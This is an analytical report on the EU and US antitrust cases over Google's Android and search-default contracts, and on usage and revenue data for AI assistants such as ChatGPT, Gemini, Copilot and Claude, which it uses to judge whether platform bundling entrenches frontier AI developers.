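Before getting the license, the phone maker also had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement. It promised not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved, even a device with no Google apps. A company that sold ordinary Android phones therefore could not try out an unapproved version, or fork, on even one model without breaking the agreement. Six of the largest phone makers refused to build devices for Fire OS, Amazon's fork, and told Amazon they were worried about clearly breaching their agreements.

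Under the third kind of contract, Google gave a percentage of its advertising revenue to phone makers and mobile networks that preinstalled no competing search service. Until March 2014, some of these deals covered a whole range of devices, so a phone maker or network that preinstalled a rival search app on one device could lose its payments on all of them. Google gradually replaced these with deals that applied to one device at a time. Between 2011 and 2016, the two types together covered more than half of the Android devices with Google's apps sold in the European Economic Area.

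The contracts reinforced one another. The Play Store license allowed phone makers to add a second search app, but the revenue share paid them not to. The ban on forks stopped them from avoiding Google's terms on even some of their models.

### The Commission's evidence on inertia

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion and gave it 90 days to end the practices. The Commission had compared phones with different preinstalled search engines. In 2016 people with Android phones made more than 95% of their searches on Google, while people with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, made more than 75% of theirs on Bing. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that only about 1% of users had downloaded a competing search app and about 10% a competing browser.

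The gap between the two kinds of phone is about 70 percentage points, but preinstallation did not cause all of it. Few people bought Windows phones, and those who did may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people did. Allcott and colleagues estimated that most Edge users would still search with Bing after making an informed choice. Phones may differ from desktops, but the estimate suggests the Commission's comparison greatly exaggerates the effect of preinstallation.

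The Commission also had evidence from phone makers, who broadly agreed that people use an app more if it is placed prominently or set as the default. Google conceded that preinstallation makes people more likely to use an app, and its staff's documents did not clearly distinguish preinstallation from default status. Chrome, which did not accept another company's search app as its default, accounted for about 75% of the use in Europe of mobile browsers not tied to one operating system.

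Google argued that anyone could quickly download a competing app for free, and that people did not bother because Google's products were better. The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted in September 2022 that downloads could in principle make up for preinstallation, but found that in practice too few people downloaded competing apps. The Commission pointed out that competing apps had similar ratings in the Play Store, and the General Court did not require the Commission to work out how much of Google's share came from quality and how much from preinstallation.

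The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association that supported Google, objected that this confuses correlation with causation and would make a company's conduct illegal whenever users could switch but don't, whatever their reasons. The objection is fair for the usage figures alone, but the Commission had other evidence that preinstallation discouraged switching and used the market shares only to confirm it.

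### What the European courts required as proof

The General Court upheld the Commission's findings on the Play Store license and the ban on forks, but it annulled the finding on revenue shares. To show that those payments were illegal, the Commission had tested whether an equally efficient competitor, meaning a rival with the same costs and abilities as the dominant firm, could match its offer.

Suppose Google pays a phone maker $10 a phone on 100 phones, as long as none of them carries another search app. A competitor wants its app on ten of them. If the phone maker agrees, it loses Google's entire $1,000, so the competitor must offer $100 for each of the ten phones. If search brings in $30 a phone, even a competitor as efficient as Google would lose money at that price. If Google's condition applied to each phone separately, the competitor would only have to beat $10 a phone.

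The General Court found four errors in the Commission's version of the calculation, although the logic behind it is sound. The court also found that the Commission was wrong to call the share of the market these deals covered "significant," and it cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Commission had never challenged the deals that applied to one device at a time.

Google appealed to the EU's highest court and lost on July 2, 2026. The ruling upheld the reduced fine, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Google Android* (2026).

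The judges said an authority must prove that the dominant company used some means other than ordinary competition on price, quality and choice, and that the practice was capable of making it harder for competitors to enter the market or stay in it. The authority needs specific evidence of the second point, but it does not have to show that the harm actually happened. The judges treated tying as a departure from ordinary competition in itself, so most of the argument in a tying case is about the effect on competitors.

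Google argued that the Commission should have compared the market with a realistic alternative in which the Play Store license had no conditions. Google had given Android away and earned its money from search, so without the conditions, it said, phone makers might have had no free operating system and competitors might have had fewer ways to reach users. The judges agreed that the Commission had to show a causal link, but did not require it to use this method. Google had to show that the conditions had benefits that justified them. The General Court had already found that Google failed to prove it needed them to recover what it spent on Android.

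Google also argued that the General Court should not have counted the effect of the revenue-share deals, because nobody had proved the deals illegal. The judges replied that an authority has to assess a practice in its actual context. A lawful contract can make another contract more harmful, as the revenue-share payments did here by removing the option to add a second search app.

Google's broadest argument was that the Commission should have applied the equally-efficient-competitor test to the Play Store license too. It reasoned that competition is supposed to drive out worse companies, so the law should step in only when a practice could drive out a company as good as Google. The judges agreed that EU law does not exist to protect inefficient companies. But they held that the test makes little sense in markets with strong network effects and high barriers to entry, where a practice may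 stop an equally efficient competitor from ever emerging. A search engine needs users to get the data and revenue that would make it as good as Google. If contracts keep users away, a test that considers only whether an equally efficient competitor could survive misses most of the harm.

This standard makes it easier for an authority to act early, but it could also lead to a ruling against a company whose users simply prefer its product. Once the Commission had shown that preinstallation distorted people's choices, the judges required Google, as the dominant company, to prove that quality explained those choices, and it could not. Separating the effect of preinstallation from that of quality is hard for either side.

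### The American case over search defaults

The US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and a second group of states followed. Judge Amit Mehta heard 48 witnesses in a ten-week trial that began in September 2023. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) presents the government's arguments, but it quotes the judge's findings at length and takes its figures from him.

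In 2021 Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion to be the default search engine, almost four times all its other search costs combined. It paid Apple $20 billion in 2022. Google's original agreement with Apple let Apple offer other search engines too, but Google asked for exclusivity in 2005, after it began to worry that Yahoo might replace it. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked to set other defaults while keeping its share of the revenue, and Google refused both times.

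About half of American searches went through defaults that these contracts covered. Another 20% came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, which also default to Google. Google's share of all searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, when Bing had 6%.

Google argued that the contracts were not exclusive, because Apple could promote other search engines in limited ways and users could change the default. Mehta rejected this because the contracts closed off the cheapest way to reach users. The appeals court had rejected a similar argument from Microsoft about downloads. Mehta also found the Play Store license exclusive in practice, because phone makers other than Samsung did not add a second browser or search box, which they thought would make the phone worse.

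The judge found three kinds of harm. First, competitors lost access to half the market for years at a time. Second, they lost data, which search engines need because they learn from what people type and click. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Third, the contracts discouraged investment. Neeva, a subscription search engine co-founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help, but it closed within four years. Venture capitalists called search a "no fly zone." Apple had the means to build a search engine, but a $20 billion payment from Google gave it a reason not to.

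The finding about data is hard to reconcile with Allcott and colleagues' work on Bing's logs, which suggested that all of Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly. Mehta considered uses of data beyond clicks on new search terms, such as correcting spelling and deciding which pages to index. He also found that Bing had become nearly as good as Google on Windows desktops, partly because of the searches it gets as Edge's default. That supports his view that more use improves a search engine, but it also shows that a search engine can come close to Google in quality and still attract few of Google's users.

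The European and American courts disagreed about some of the contracts:

| Contract | European courts | US trial court |
|---|---|---|
| Play Store license that required Search and Chrome | Illegal | Illegal |
| Ban on selling devices with unapproved Android versions | Illegal where it covered devices without Google's apps | Claim dismissed in 2023, before the trial |
| Revenue shares for phone makers and carriers that carried no rival search service | Not proved illegal for whole ranges of devices; never challenged for single devices | Illegal |
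| Payments to Apple and Mozilla for the default in their browsers | Not part of the case | Illegal |

The difference on revenue shares comes largely from the method. Mehta looked at the combined effect of all the contracts and found that no sensible phone maker would turn the money down. He did not ask whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the payments.

### How the remedy reaches Gemini

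AI assistants hardly came up at the 2023 trial. By the 2025 hearing on remedies, Mehta thought they had "changed the course of this case." Some assistants look up information in a search index before they answer, so people can use them for many of the same tasks as a search engine. Mehta found that they had not replaced search engines but could threaten Google's dominance. An Apple executive testified that AI companies might become a greater threat to Google than its existing search rivals.

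Mehta therefore wrote AI products into the remedy, which he announced in September 2025 and turned into a final judgment that December. Google itself had proposed that the limits on its contracts should cover them. The September ruling bars Google from

- licensing the Play Store or any other Google app on condition that a company distributes or gives a particular place to Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app;
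- paying for the placement of one of these products on condition that a company also places another;
- paying on condition that a company keeps one of them in place for more than a year;
- forbidding a partner to carry a competing search engine, browser or AI product at the same time.

In the United States, the rule on licenses ends the tie that the Commission condemned in 2018 and stops Google from repeating it with Gemini. Mehta extended the rules to Gemini as a precaution, so that Google could not use the "same anticompetitive playbook" again. He had not found that Google monopolized AI assistants, or even that they formed a separate market.

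Google can still pay for placement. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall the Gemini app. Such a deal remains lawful if Samsung can also carry ChatGPT and reconsider after a year. Phone and browser makers must also be free to set different default search engines in different versions of an operating system or in a private browsing mode.

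The ban on exclusivity helps a competitor that wants its app on the phone more than one that wants its assistant to open from the power button. Suppose Google offers a phone maker $8 a phone to have the button open Gemini, and a smaller developer can offer $3. The phone maker can now install both apps, but it will still sell the button to Google. The one-year limit on contracts lets the smaller developer bid again, which helps only if it can then pay more. Both rules apply to Google's contracts with other companies, so they do not keep Google from building Gemini into its own products.

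The government had asked Mehta to ban search payments altogether and to make Google sell Chrome. He rejected the sale because he did not think the link between Google's contracts and its dominance was strong enough to justify it. He was more hesitant about banning payments. He accepted that a ban might revive competition, and that without one, companies would tend to stick with Google because it could pay the most. But he feared that a ban would deprive phone and browser makers of money they needed, and might lead to higher prices or worse products for their customers.

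Mehta was also more willing to accept continued payments because AI developers were in a stronger financial position to compete with Google than existing search engines. Investors had funded AI developers even though Google's defaults may have scared them away from search. This is evidence against the claim that control of defaults is enough to keep new developers from raising money. However, investors may have backed those developers because they expected AI to open a new way to reach users, and platform owners have since begun to use it for their own assistants.

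Mehta also ordered Google to help its competitors catch up. Qualified companies, which can include AI developers that plan to compete in search, will get a one-time copy of some of Google's search index and user data. For five years they can also buy search results and text ads from Google. They can use Google's results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to push them to build their own systems. An AI developer could use the data and results to give its assistant better information about the web, but it would not get Gemini's conversations or any part of the Gemini model.

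### The appeals

The remedy lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google gave notice of appeal in January 2026 and asked Mehta to put his ruling on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed on February 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

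Google argues that it won the defaults "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the search engine that served their users best and earned them the most, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. It also objects to sharing data and search results with AI companies, because AI products were not part of the markets it was found to have monopolized. The Justice Department replies that Google accepted limits on its Gemini contracts and has not explained why one part of the remedy should cover AI and the other should not. The department also points out that Google disputes Mehta's findings of harm only for the browser contracts. The Android contracts alone covered 19.4% of American searches, which the department considers enough to uphold the verdict.

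In their own appeal, the Justice Department and the states want the court to reconsider whether to ban Google's payments for default placement. They read a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont to mean that a judge must first make sure a remedy restores competition, and can consider harm to other companies only when choosing among remedies that do. Mehta never decided whether his remedy would work without a payment ban. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes state enforcers' warning that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v Google amicus brief* summarizes a supporting brief from eight economists, lawyers and technologists.

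The legal argument for a payment ban is strong, but a ban has drawbacks. Mehta cited a study that found a ban would significantly cut Google's market share and leave users worse off, because most of them prefer Google. The Justice Department answers that the study was not designed to measure the long-run benefits of competition. The department also warns that waiting may waste the chance AI has created for competitors, since Google can use its search profits to buy placement before new products become established.

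The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the argument when the department filed its final brief on October 21. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that the two sides are meanwhile fighting in Mehta's court over how to carry out the remedy, with Google accusing the government of demanding more than he ordered. Europe has gone further on phone access, ordering Google in July 2026 to open Android functions to competing assistants.

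### Reading intent and effect from the paperwork

Internal documents are good evidence of what a company wanted. The General Court relied on Google's own documents and statements to find that it had designed the ban on forks partly to deny unapproved versions of Android a market. The written record in the American case has gaps because Google destroyed employees' chat messages for years after it was legally obliged to keep them, and trained its staff not to create "bad" evidence. Those messages might have shown more about its motives, but a motive would not prove that a contract worked, because a company can try to exclude a competitor that would have failed anyway.

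The contracts give firmer evidence of what phone makers could not do and how many phones this affected. The payments also suggest that defaults matter, because Google would have had little reason to pay $26.3 billion a year to be the default search engine if it expected people to switch back anyway. In 2020 it estimated that without the Safari default it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices. This was a forecast, and Google had reasons to plan for a bad outcome, but it knew more about its users than any outside researcher.

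A high price alone does not show that Google was paying to shut out competitors. Google earns more from each search than Bing does, so it could outbid Microsoft for Safari even in a fair auction. Apple's failed attempts to get more freedom are better evidence, because they show that Google wanted exclusivity as well as the default. Mehta also found that Google's partners renewed without seriously considering anyone else, partly because the contracts had kept competitors too small to make a good offer.

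The hardest question is how good those competitors would have become without the contracts. Google's own expert told Mehta that "nobody is going to" reconstruct such a world. Like the appeals court in the Microsoft case, the judges in both cases declined to require that reconstruction, so neither ruling establishes how the market would have developed.

The changes Google made in Europe after the 2018 decision provide a partial test. Google began licensing its apps there separately from Search and Chrome, for a fee, and let phone makers also sell devices with forks. Android remained the most widely used phone system in Europe, which counts against Google's warning that its model depended on the conditions. Google also kept nearly all of its share of mobile search, even after it added a choice screen. But by then its competitors had been short of users for seven years, and Google was still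 allowed to pay for placement. The American experiment has the same limitation, because Allcott and colleagues could only test Bing as it was in 2024, after Safari had sent its searches to Google by default for nearly twenty years.

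## Usage data on AI assistants with and without a platform

The evidence on AI assistants themselves consists mostly of user counts that companies and market trackers have published over the past two years. If bundling increases use, assistants that come with a platform should have pulled ahead of those that do not, and the counts only partly support this. Gemini has grown enormously, but ChatGPT is still larger. Claude, which has no phone, browser or office suite behind it, has grown faster than both, though from a small base. Copilot comes with Windows, which runs about 70% of the world's desktop computers, but has gained little use among consumers.

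### What the counts include

In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a digest of an interview. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) says that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app in October. Someone who opens an assistant every third week would count in nearly every monthly total but only one weekly total in three, so ChatGPT's lead is wider than the difference between these figures.

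Outside trackers provide some of the missing data. Sensor Tower estimates the use of apps and websites around the world, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for the end of May. Comscore tracks the online activity of a panel of Americans who agree to share it, while Pew Research Center surveys people.

| Assistant | Recent figure | Who counted | Does it include brief contact with a built-in feature? |
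|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly users, November 2026 | OpenAI | Rarely an issue, since most people open it on purpose |
| Gemini | Over 1 billion monthly users, October 2026 | Alphabet | Probably not Gmail or Search, but probably the Android power button |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | 30 million paid seats, July 2026 | Microsoft | No, but it includes seats that nobody uses |
| Copilot for consumers | 5 million US desktop visitors, March 2026 | Comscore | Mostly not, but a wider count gives 44 million |
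| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly users, May 2025 | Meta | Almost certainly |
| Claude | 245 million monthly users, May 2026 | Sensor Tower | Rarely an issue |
| Grok | 8% of US adults have used it, February 2026 | Pew | Possibly, if people remember using it inside X |

The table's two figures for consumer Copilot both come from Comscore and cover the same month. Comscore's (2026) ranking of chatbots for March 2026 gave Copilot 5 million American desktop visitors, Gemini 10.7 million and ChatGPT 33.9 million. Its quarterly report gave Copilot 44 million, Gemini 30 million and ChatGPT 87 million, according to Rallies' *Comscore Reports 1,858% Claude Growth and 55% ChatGPT Conversation Increase* (2026). The quarterly report's counts are less than three times the ranking's for ChatGPT and Gemini but almost nine times for Copilot. This is most likely because they include people who encountered Copilot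 inside other Microsoft products, in which case most of Copilot's audience has only brief contact with it. Light use also inflates the quarterly report's count for ChatGPT, whose 87 million desktop visitors had 244 million conversations that month, fewer than three each.

Market shares can also mislead. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% in May, with 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini's at 27.7%, with 662 million, and Claude's at 10.3%, with 245 million. These figures imply a total of about 2.4 billion, which must be the sum of every assistant's users, so a person who uses two assistants is counted twice. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 30 of them also start using Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 77% although nobody has stopped using it. Nolan reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026) that another tracker, Apptopia, already had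 ChatGPT's share of the app market at 45.3% early in the year, down from 69.1% in January 2025.

Counting prompts, the questions and requests people type, better shows how much they use each assistant. On Comscore's panel of 500,000 to 1 million people, ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11% (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*). Comscore gave no margins of error. Total use was growing, and if it grew by at least 40%, people sent ChatGPT at least as many prompts in June as in January.

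### Gemini on Android and elsewhere

9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) cites court documents showing that the Gemini app had 90 million monthly users in October 2024 and 350 million in March 2025. Google began paying Samsung to preinstall the app in January 2025. The growth is consistent with placement winning users, but Google also released a stronger model and an iPhone version of the app in the same months, so the timing doesn't show how much of the growth came from each.

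Since then Alphabet has reported 650 million users in October 2025, 950 million in July 2026 and just over a billion that October. Sensor Tower's estimate for the end of May 2026 was 662 million, almost 300 million below Alphabet's July figure, and two months of growth cannot explain the gap. Perhaps Alphabet counts people who only hold down the power button to set a timer, which an outside tracker may miss. 9to5Google thought that Alphabet's total covered only the standalone app, not Gemini's appearances in other Google products. If so, it excludes a lot of incidental use. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users by Besanson's figures, and few of them had set out to use AI.

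Some of Gemini's growth clearly has little to do with Android. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* reports that in December 2025 Gemini had 12.8 million American visitors on phones, up 137% in a year, and 12.3 million on desktop computers, up 648%. Desktop visitors grew from a much lower base, but they also increased by more, about 10.7 million against 7.4 million on phones. Android's power button cannot have brought in the desktop visitors, though Google's Chrome may have brought some, since by then it offered Gemini to desktop users in the United States.

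Better products also drew users. In September 2025 Google credited a new image generator with attracting 23 million users to the Gemini app. That is less than a tenth of the 300 million users Gemini added between March and October that year, but the image generator had only just come out when Google gave the figure.

### Copilot in Windows and in Office

In the December 2025 figures, Copilot had 33.4 million American desktop visitors, 28% fewer than a year before, even though Microsoft's control of Windows should help it there. ChatGPT's desktop audience grew by 83% to 56.4 million. Copilot's phone audience more than tripled to 10.6 million, although Microsoft has no phone operating system of its own. If Comscore's quarterly report for March used the same method, Copilot had recovered to 44 million desktop visitors by then, but ChatGPT had grown faster over the same three months.

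Copilot users sent an average of 7.1 prompts per conversation in March 2026, compared with 4.9 on ChatGPT and 4.6 on Gemini, according to Comscore. The difference may reflect office work more than enthusiasm for Copilot, because rewriting a report takes more prompts than asking about the weather.

Microsoft mostly sells businesses the full version of Copilot as an add-on to Microsoft 365. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, paid seats rose from 15 million in January 2026 to 20 million in the spring and 30 million in July. The July figure was about 7% of the more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats that businesses pay for. The list price is $30 a month, but many customers were getting 20% to 40% off. Most employers have evidently not chosen to pay for Copilot, even though it sits inside programs that people open every day, such as Word and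 Outlook.

Many employees with a paid Copilot seat rarely used it. According to a leaked memo by the Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou, which The Decoder first reported in July, less than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's business seats included paid Copilot, and 20% to 30% of the people with those seats used it weekly (*Azure Tops $100B, Copilot Paid Seats Jump to 30M in Microsoft*). That would mean at most 4 to 6 million weekly users, or about 1% of business seats. The memo's figure excludes people who use a free version of Copilot.

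Copilot's jump from 20 to 30 million seats came in the quarter when Microsoft started selling E7, a Microsoft 365 package that includes Copilot, security and management software in its price. This is the closest thing to a test of bundling in Copilot's history, and the result fits the theory that customers will take an assistant as part of a suite when they would not have bought it alone. But the discounts could also explain much of the jump, and Microsoft had improved the product in March by letting Copilot use Anthropic's Claude models. By October, Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026), and E7 had millions. Microsoft gave only growth rates for Copilot that month, not a new total, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year,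 but Microsoft did not give the starting number.

Besanson's tables, which may enter the policy debate, include less reliable Copilot figures. They list 33 million active users, 15 million of them paying, and give a conversion rate of 35.8%. But 15 million is 45% of 33 million, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong or describe a different group. The tables also cite Ramp, a corporate card company, for a fall in Copilot's share of paying AI users from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Company card payments show which firms buy a product but give little indication of how many people use it, so this figure may come from another source.

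### Meta AI and Grok inside social apps

Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that a billion people a month used Meta AI across the company's apps. In the United States, 14% of adults, or about 37 million people, had ever used it by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). In December 2025, Comscore counted 1.3 million Americans using Meta AI on a phone. That count probably covers Meta AI's own app and website and misses the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram. The gap still suggests that very few people who come across Meta AI in those apps like it enough to seek it out. For ChatGPT, Comscore counted 34.5 million phone visitors, equal to almost a third of the adults who had ever used it.

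Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, comes with the social network X. Grok had 1.65 million desktop visitors in March, up 10% in a month, the slowest growth of the seven assistants in Comscore's ranking. X is much smaller than WhatsApp or Instagram, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a large platform can help an assistant.

### ChatGPT and Claude without a platform

More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg report that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed in December 2026. In February OpenAI had about 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. ChatGPT has more than three times as many paying users as Copilot had paid seats in July, even though OpenAI has no office suite to sell subscriptions through. Fry said people send ChatGPT about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google receives. That figure may be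 too high, because OpenAI chose the definition, which covers anything that would once have sent someone to a search engine. About 250 million people a week talk or dictate to ChatGPT, though the voice assistant button on most phones opens a different assistant.

Claude's growth is harder to reconcile with the idea that an assistant needs a platform. Its desktop conversations in the United States rose from about 1 million in October 2025 to 22 million in March 2026. Besanson quotes one traffic tracker's estimate that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 722 million in March. A rival tracker's total for those three months was about a tenth lower. About one in four of Ramp's business customers paid for Anthropic's products in March. On Comscore's panel, Claude's share of prompts rose by 9 percentage points in the first half of 2026 and Gemini's by 13, which is not a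 large difference given how much Google could do to promote Gemini.

Platforms seem to matter more for people who are less keen on AI. Pew's survey shows this by age:

| Have ever used | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over | Older group as a share of younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 61% | 19% | 31% |
| Gemini | 30% | 11% | 37% |
| Copilot | 17% | 10% | 59% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 10% | 71% |

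Older people are far less likely than younger people to use assistants they have to seek out, but the gap is much smaller for Copilot and Meta AI. Among Americans under 30, more than four times as many had used ChatGPT as Meta AI, but among those over 65, fewer than twice as many had. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, and Facebook and Messenger have many older users anyway. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if many people never look for an assistant and use whichever one they come across. Such people resemble the third of Allcott and colleagues' participants who never reconsidered their search engine. A developer without a platform may struggle to reach them later, though they are probably not the heaviest users or the ones who would pay.

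None of these comparisons keeps the product the same. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and became almost a synonym for AI before Gemini had its name, so its lead could reflect timing. Copilot's weak numbers could reflect its price or its quality. Google removed two of the three Gemini models from free accounts on October 9, 2026, which will affect use for reasons unrelated to Android. Google moved phones from its old Assistant to Gemini in stages, so it could compare phones that switched early with similar phones that switched late. That comparison would answer the question far better than national totals, but only Google has the data.

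### September 2026, when two platforms changed at once

The closest public equivalent of such a test came in September 2026. Google began its final changeover from Google Assistant to Gemini on September 4, and Apple released Siri AI ten days later. If a new default quickly drew people away from other assistants, Gemini's usage should have jumped and ChatGPT's growth should have slowed.

The Gemini app's growth slowed while ChatGPT's sped up. Gemini added about 50 million monthly users between July and October, half its average quarterly gain over the previous nine months. ChatGPT added about 100 million weekly users between February and early September, then 200 million in the next two months. It also kept growing after Meta's terms pushed it out of WhatsApp in January.

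This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect, but not against a slow one. Siri AI was still in beta, and iPhone owners in the EU could not get it. Many Android users had switched to Gemini months before the final changeover, so the changeover itself may have added few new users. Students returning to school in September may also have affected usage. Internet Explorer took about three years to overtake Navigator, and no one could have predicted that after two months.

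### How many people use more than one assistant

Most of the economic models predict that tying hurts rivals less when people use several products side by side. In Comscore's *AI Assistants Go Mobile* (2025), more than 85% of users of the leading assistants used only one.

Comscore's newer totals allow a rough check on how many people use several assistants. The desktop visitor counts for the seven assistants in its March 2026 ranking add up to 54.6 million, but only 44.4 million different people visited them. The extra 10.2 million comes from counting people who used several assistants more than once. If each of them used exactly two, they made up 23% of all visitors, and if some used three or more, they made up less. The December 2025 figures are similar, with at most about a quarter of people using several assistants on desktops and under a fifth on phones.

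These estimates count someone who uses Copilot on a work computer and ChatGPT on their phone as loyal to one assistant on each device. Actual multi-homing is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher among people who use AI at work. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributed ChatGPT's falling share partly to people trying competing products and making them part of their routine.

If most people do use only one assistant, platform owners have a strong motive to bundle, according to the tying models. In Choi and colleagues' model, if 80% of people are loyal to one assistant, the owner's gain from bundling is four fifths of what it would be if nobody used more than one. But the same loyalty now protects ChatGPT, which 33.9 million of the 44.4 million people in the March ranking used, or about three in four.

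### What could hold users in place

Stored memory is the most discussed way an assistant could lock people in. After two years of conversations, an assistant may have stored a user's allergies, their children's names and how they like their letters written. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people on individual plans used ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. This could reflect growing attachment, or ChatGPT may have become better at more things.

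An assistant's memory of a user is fairly easy to move, because most of it fits on a few pages of text. Anthropic and Google both offer import tools that take a few minutes to use. The user pastes a ready-made request into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored, and then pastes the answer into the new one. Old conversations and projects are a bigger loss, because people can usually download them but may find them hard to use elsewhere. In Choi and Jeon's example, tying was profitable only if the switching cost was more than twice the quality gap. A few minutes of copying and pasting probably would not be enough unless the two assistants were nearly equal in quality.

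Gemini can search a Gmail account with little or no setup. ChatGPT and Claude can also connect to Gmail or Outlook if the user gives permission, so a person who switches assistants does not lose access to their mail. But these assistants depend on Google and Microsoft to keep the connections open and working well. Either company can change the terms on which rivals reach the data, much as Microsoft kept Netscape waiting for an interface it needed.

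An assistant needs system permissions to act inside other apps, but a rival in its own window works just as well for help with an essay or a spreadsheet formula. Platform owners' advantage should therefore grow as people ask assistants to do things for them instead of asking questions. Most of the usage figures from 2024 and 2025 come from before that shift had gone far.

Employers' contracts may lock people in the most, because employees do not choose them. Microsoft said in October 2026 that the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had risen more than eightfold in a year. A company that buys Microsoft's E7 plan gets Copilot and its security software under one contract, so dropping Copilot means renegotiating the rest or paying for something it no longer uses. IT departments also have to check any new assistant before giving it access to company files, which may cost more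 than the subscription.

However, an employer's choice of assistant no longer determines which developer's model its staff use. Copilot can send requests to models from several developers, including Anthropic, and 90% of Copilot queries now go through an automatic mode that selects the model for the user. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented this as a way to keep customers from getting stuck with one model, but it also gives Microsoft control of a new default. A frontier developer without an office suite can reach millions of workers this way, as long as Microsoft's software keeps sending queries to its model.

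## Evidence on whether users and revenue decide who can build frontier models

Bundling can entrench a frontier developer only if the extra users bring it something it needs to train its next model and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as money, training data, or a contract with a platform owner that buys models instead of making them. An assistant can have hundreds of millions of users and earn very little from them, while a developer whose model answers Copilot's queries earns money without gaining users of its own.

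### What a default earns next to what training costs

In a hypothetical case, a default raises an assistant's use by 20 percentage points across one billion phones, adding 200 million users. The default is worth $1 billion a year if each of them brings in $5 a year, or $10 billion if each brings in $50. If computing for each user costs $4 a year, the $1 billion falls to $200 million.

OpenAI's results suggest where in that range a real assistant falls. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said consumers and businesses each brought in about half (孙, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, 2026). Consumer revenue was therefore running at about $20 billion a year, or $17 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

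Nearly all the revenue behind that average comes from subscribers, who are only about one in twelve users. Advertising, OpenAI's main way to earn from everyone else, had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, or roughly $1 per free user. The 200 million people in the example would bring in $3.3 billion a year if they matched ChatGPT's average user and about $200 million if none of them subscribed. People who use an assistant because it opens from the power button probably subscribe less often than people who looked for it. But OpenAI's advertising business was less than 200 days old, and Google would surely earn more per person from its own.

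In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research and future models ($9.7 billion) as on computing to serve customers ($2.4 billion). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, took these figures from the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the stock market.

The $9.7 billion may include the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, put computing costs at 48% of revenue, apparently for the second quarter, which comes to $5.5 billion. Anthropic's total expenses in the first quarter were about $6.4 billion. Even if all of that went on computing, the half-year total would be about $11.9 billion, less than the $12.1 billion that the two figures add up to. If the $9.7 billion does include the cost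 of serving customers, research took $7.3 billion, still three times as much.

At a yearly pace, these sums compare as follows:

| Sum | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Invented default, 200 million users at $5 each | 1 |
| Invented default, 200 million users at $50 each | 10 |
| Anthropic's computing for research, first half of 2026 | 15 to 19 |
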